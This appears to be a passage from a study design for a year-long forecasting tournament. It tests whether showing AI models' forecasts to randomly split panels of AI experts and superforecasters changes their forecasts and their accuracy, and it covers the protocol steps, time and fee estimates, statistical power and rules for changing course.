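Suppose the organiser recruits 100 AI experts and 100 superforecasters for 12 monthly rounds. Each round has five short-run questions, which resolve within about six months, and one long-run question, for a total of 60 short-run and 12 long-run questions. The short-run questions should cover different subjects, such as benchmarks, investment, regulation and accidents.

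The organiser divides the people at random into two groups of 100, each with 50 experts and 50 superforecasters. Each group sees the models' forecasts on a different half of the questions. Everyone gets the same amount of help, so the prizes stay fair. Closely related questions should go in the same half, since a model's forecast on one can influence answers to another. Splitting the crowd loses very little accuracy because, at a correlation of 0.3, 100 people are equivalent to 3.26 independent forecasters and 200 people to 3.29.

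Each round then has seven steps:

1. **Store the models' forecasts.** Before the round opens, the organiser puts each question to systems from at least three developers, in several wordings, and saves the answers.
2. **Collect blind forecasts with reasons.** The background documents contain definitions and data but no estimates of the answer. People may use AI to find facts, but they don't ask it for a forecast.
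3. **Record AI use.** People fill in the short form described earlier. For long-run questions, they also list any published estimates they remember.
4. **Share evidence without numbers.** The organiser circulates the panel's reasons and the facts that the models found, after removing every probability. Everyone then changes or confirms their forecast.
5. **Show the models' forecasts to one group.** People see each system's forecast separately, with its date, its main sources and any earlier estimates it read. The other group sees nothing new.
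6. **Collect final forecasts.** Everyone changes or confirms their forecast again and names the fact or argument that mattered most.
7. **Publish the aggregates separately.** The organiser reports the blind median, the final median of each group and the models' median, and shows experts and superforecasters separately.

The organiser can add a combined forecast, as long as the formula was fixed in advance. For long-run questions, the formula should not include an extremizing factor, because there are no outcomes to fit the factor to.

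The flat fee and bonus described earlier would suit the short-run questions. For the long-run questions, rewarding useful evidence makes more sense than reciprocal scoring.

If the organiser repeats a long-run question, they should run step 1 of the new round before publishing the old results. Otherwise the models can find last year's human median and return it as their forecast.

Some steps have better support than others. The times below are for six questions. The 44 minutes is LEAP's median for experts, and the other times are guesses.

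| Step | Expert's time per round | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Store the models' forecasts | none | Inference |
| Blind forecasts with reasons | 44 minutes | Experiments with other people's forecasts; inference for AI forecasts |
| Record of AI use | 9 minutes | Inference |
| Evidence without numbers, second forecast | 18 minutes | Experiments on sharing reasons, with mixed results |
| Models' forecasts, final forecast | 12 minutes | Experiments that showed one model's forecast; inference for several |
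| Separate aggregates | none | Arithmetic, and experiments that combined forecasts afterwards |

This comes to 83 minutes a month, or about 17 hours a year. Superforecasters would need about 26 hours a year if they spend 90 minutes on the blind forecasts, as they do in LEAP. At LEAP's rates of pay per minute, the fees for all 200 people would be about $520,000 a year. Participants would probably spend longer than these estimates, because LEAP's timer misses research done elsewhere. If experts will give only an hour, the organiser should drop the evidence step, which takes 18 minutes and has only weak evidence in its favour.

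### What the numbers can show

The organiser can measure how far the models' forecasts move people on a long-run question without waiting for the outcome. Suppose the panel's final forecasts have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, which is plausible for people who disagree as much as these do. With 100 people in each group, the smallest difference that the organiser would detect four times out of five is

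2.8 × 2 × √(2/100) = 0.79.

This is like a shift from 2% to 4.3%, so the organiser could detect only a large effect from a single question. Adjusting for the blind forecasts makes the test much more sensitive. If their correlation with the final forecasts is 0.9, the detectable difference falls to 0.35, like a shift from 2% to 2.8%. People who start at 2% and see a model forecast of 6% would move that far if they gave the model's forecast a weight of about 0.3. To detect a weight as low as the 0.14 found in 2018, the organiser would have to pool several questions.

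It is much harder to tell whether the models' forecasts made people more accurate, because that depends on how many questions resolve. The next table gives rough figures for three cases, assuming in each that all the questions are alike and resolve independently.

| Aggregate without the models' forecasts | Aggregate with them | Probability the evidence supports | Gain in Brier score | Questions needed |
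|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 70% | 70% | 0.0025 | about 2,600 |
| 60% | 70% | 70% | 0.01 | about 660 |
| 40% | 50% | 70% | 0.05 | about 26 |

Sixty questions could therefore be enough to show that models help correct a large shared error, such as underestimating AI progress, but too few to show that models improve forecasts that are already good. The outcomes of questions about AI also tend to be correlated, so 60 of them may provide no more information than 20 or 30 independent ones. An organiser who wants a clear result on accuracy should plan for it to take several years.

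### When to change course

The organiser should write down in advance what would make them change the protocol. The thresholds here are judgment calls, and another organiser might reasonably choose different ones.

Participants may start consulting models before they make their blind forecasts. This is probably happening if the blind forecasts are much closer to the stored model forecasts in later rounds than in the first. The organiser could then invite 40 randomly chosen participants to make their blind forecasts in a supervised session and compare these with everyone else's. If more than a fifth of the people who were not supposed to see the models' forecasts say they saw one, the randomised comparison has lost much of its value.

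On long-run questions, the organiser should mainly watch for forecasters agreeing without new evidence. If everyone moves one third of the way toward the same AI forecast, the standard deviation of their forecasts falls by one third. If the standard deviation falls by more than that among people who saw the models' forecasts, and most of them can't name a new fact, the organiser should stop showing those forecasts and share only the evidence.

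Some model forecasts aren't fit to show to forecasters. If a system's answer changes by a factor of three when the organiser rewords the question without changing its meaning, that change is as large as the difference between AIRO and LEAP for 2050. The organiser should rewrite the question or leave that system out. If a system's answer changes substantially when it has no access to earlier estimates, the answer it gives without them is the better one to combine with human forecasts.

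People may also get tired. The number of experts who completed LEAP's survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but by only 4% between the second and third. If this tournament lost more than a quarter of its forecasters after the first round, that would be a reason to ask four questions a month instead of six.

The organiser should wait longer to act on accuracy than on the other triggers. If two aggregates typically differ by five percentage points, a gap of 0.02 between their Brier scores after 20 questions could still be chance. After 60 questions, the organiser can compare the final forecasts of people who saw the models' forecasts with a simple average of the blind median and the models' median. If the simple average is clearly more accurate, there is no reason to keep asking experts for the last two forecasts, and the organiser can run the two panels separately.
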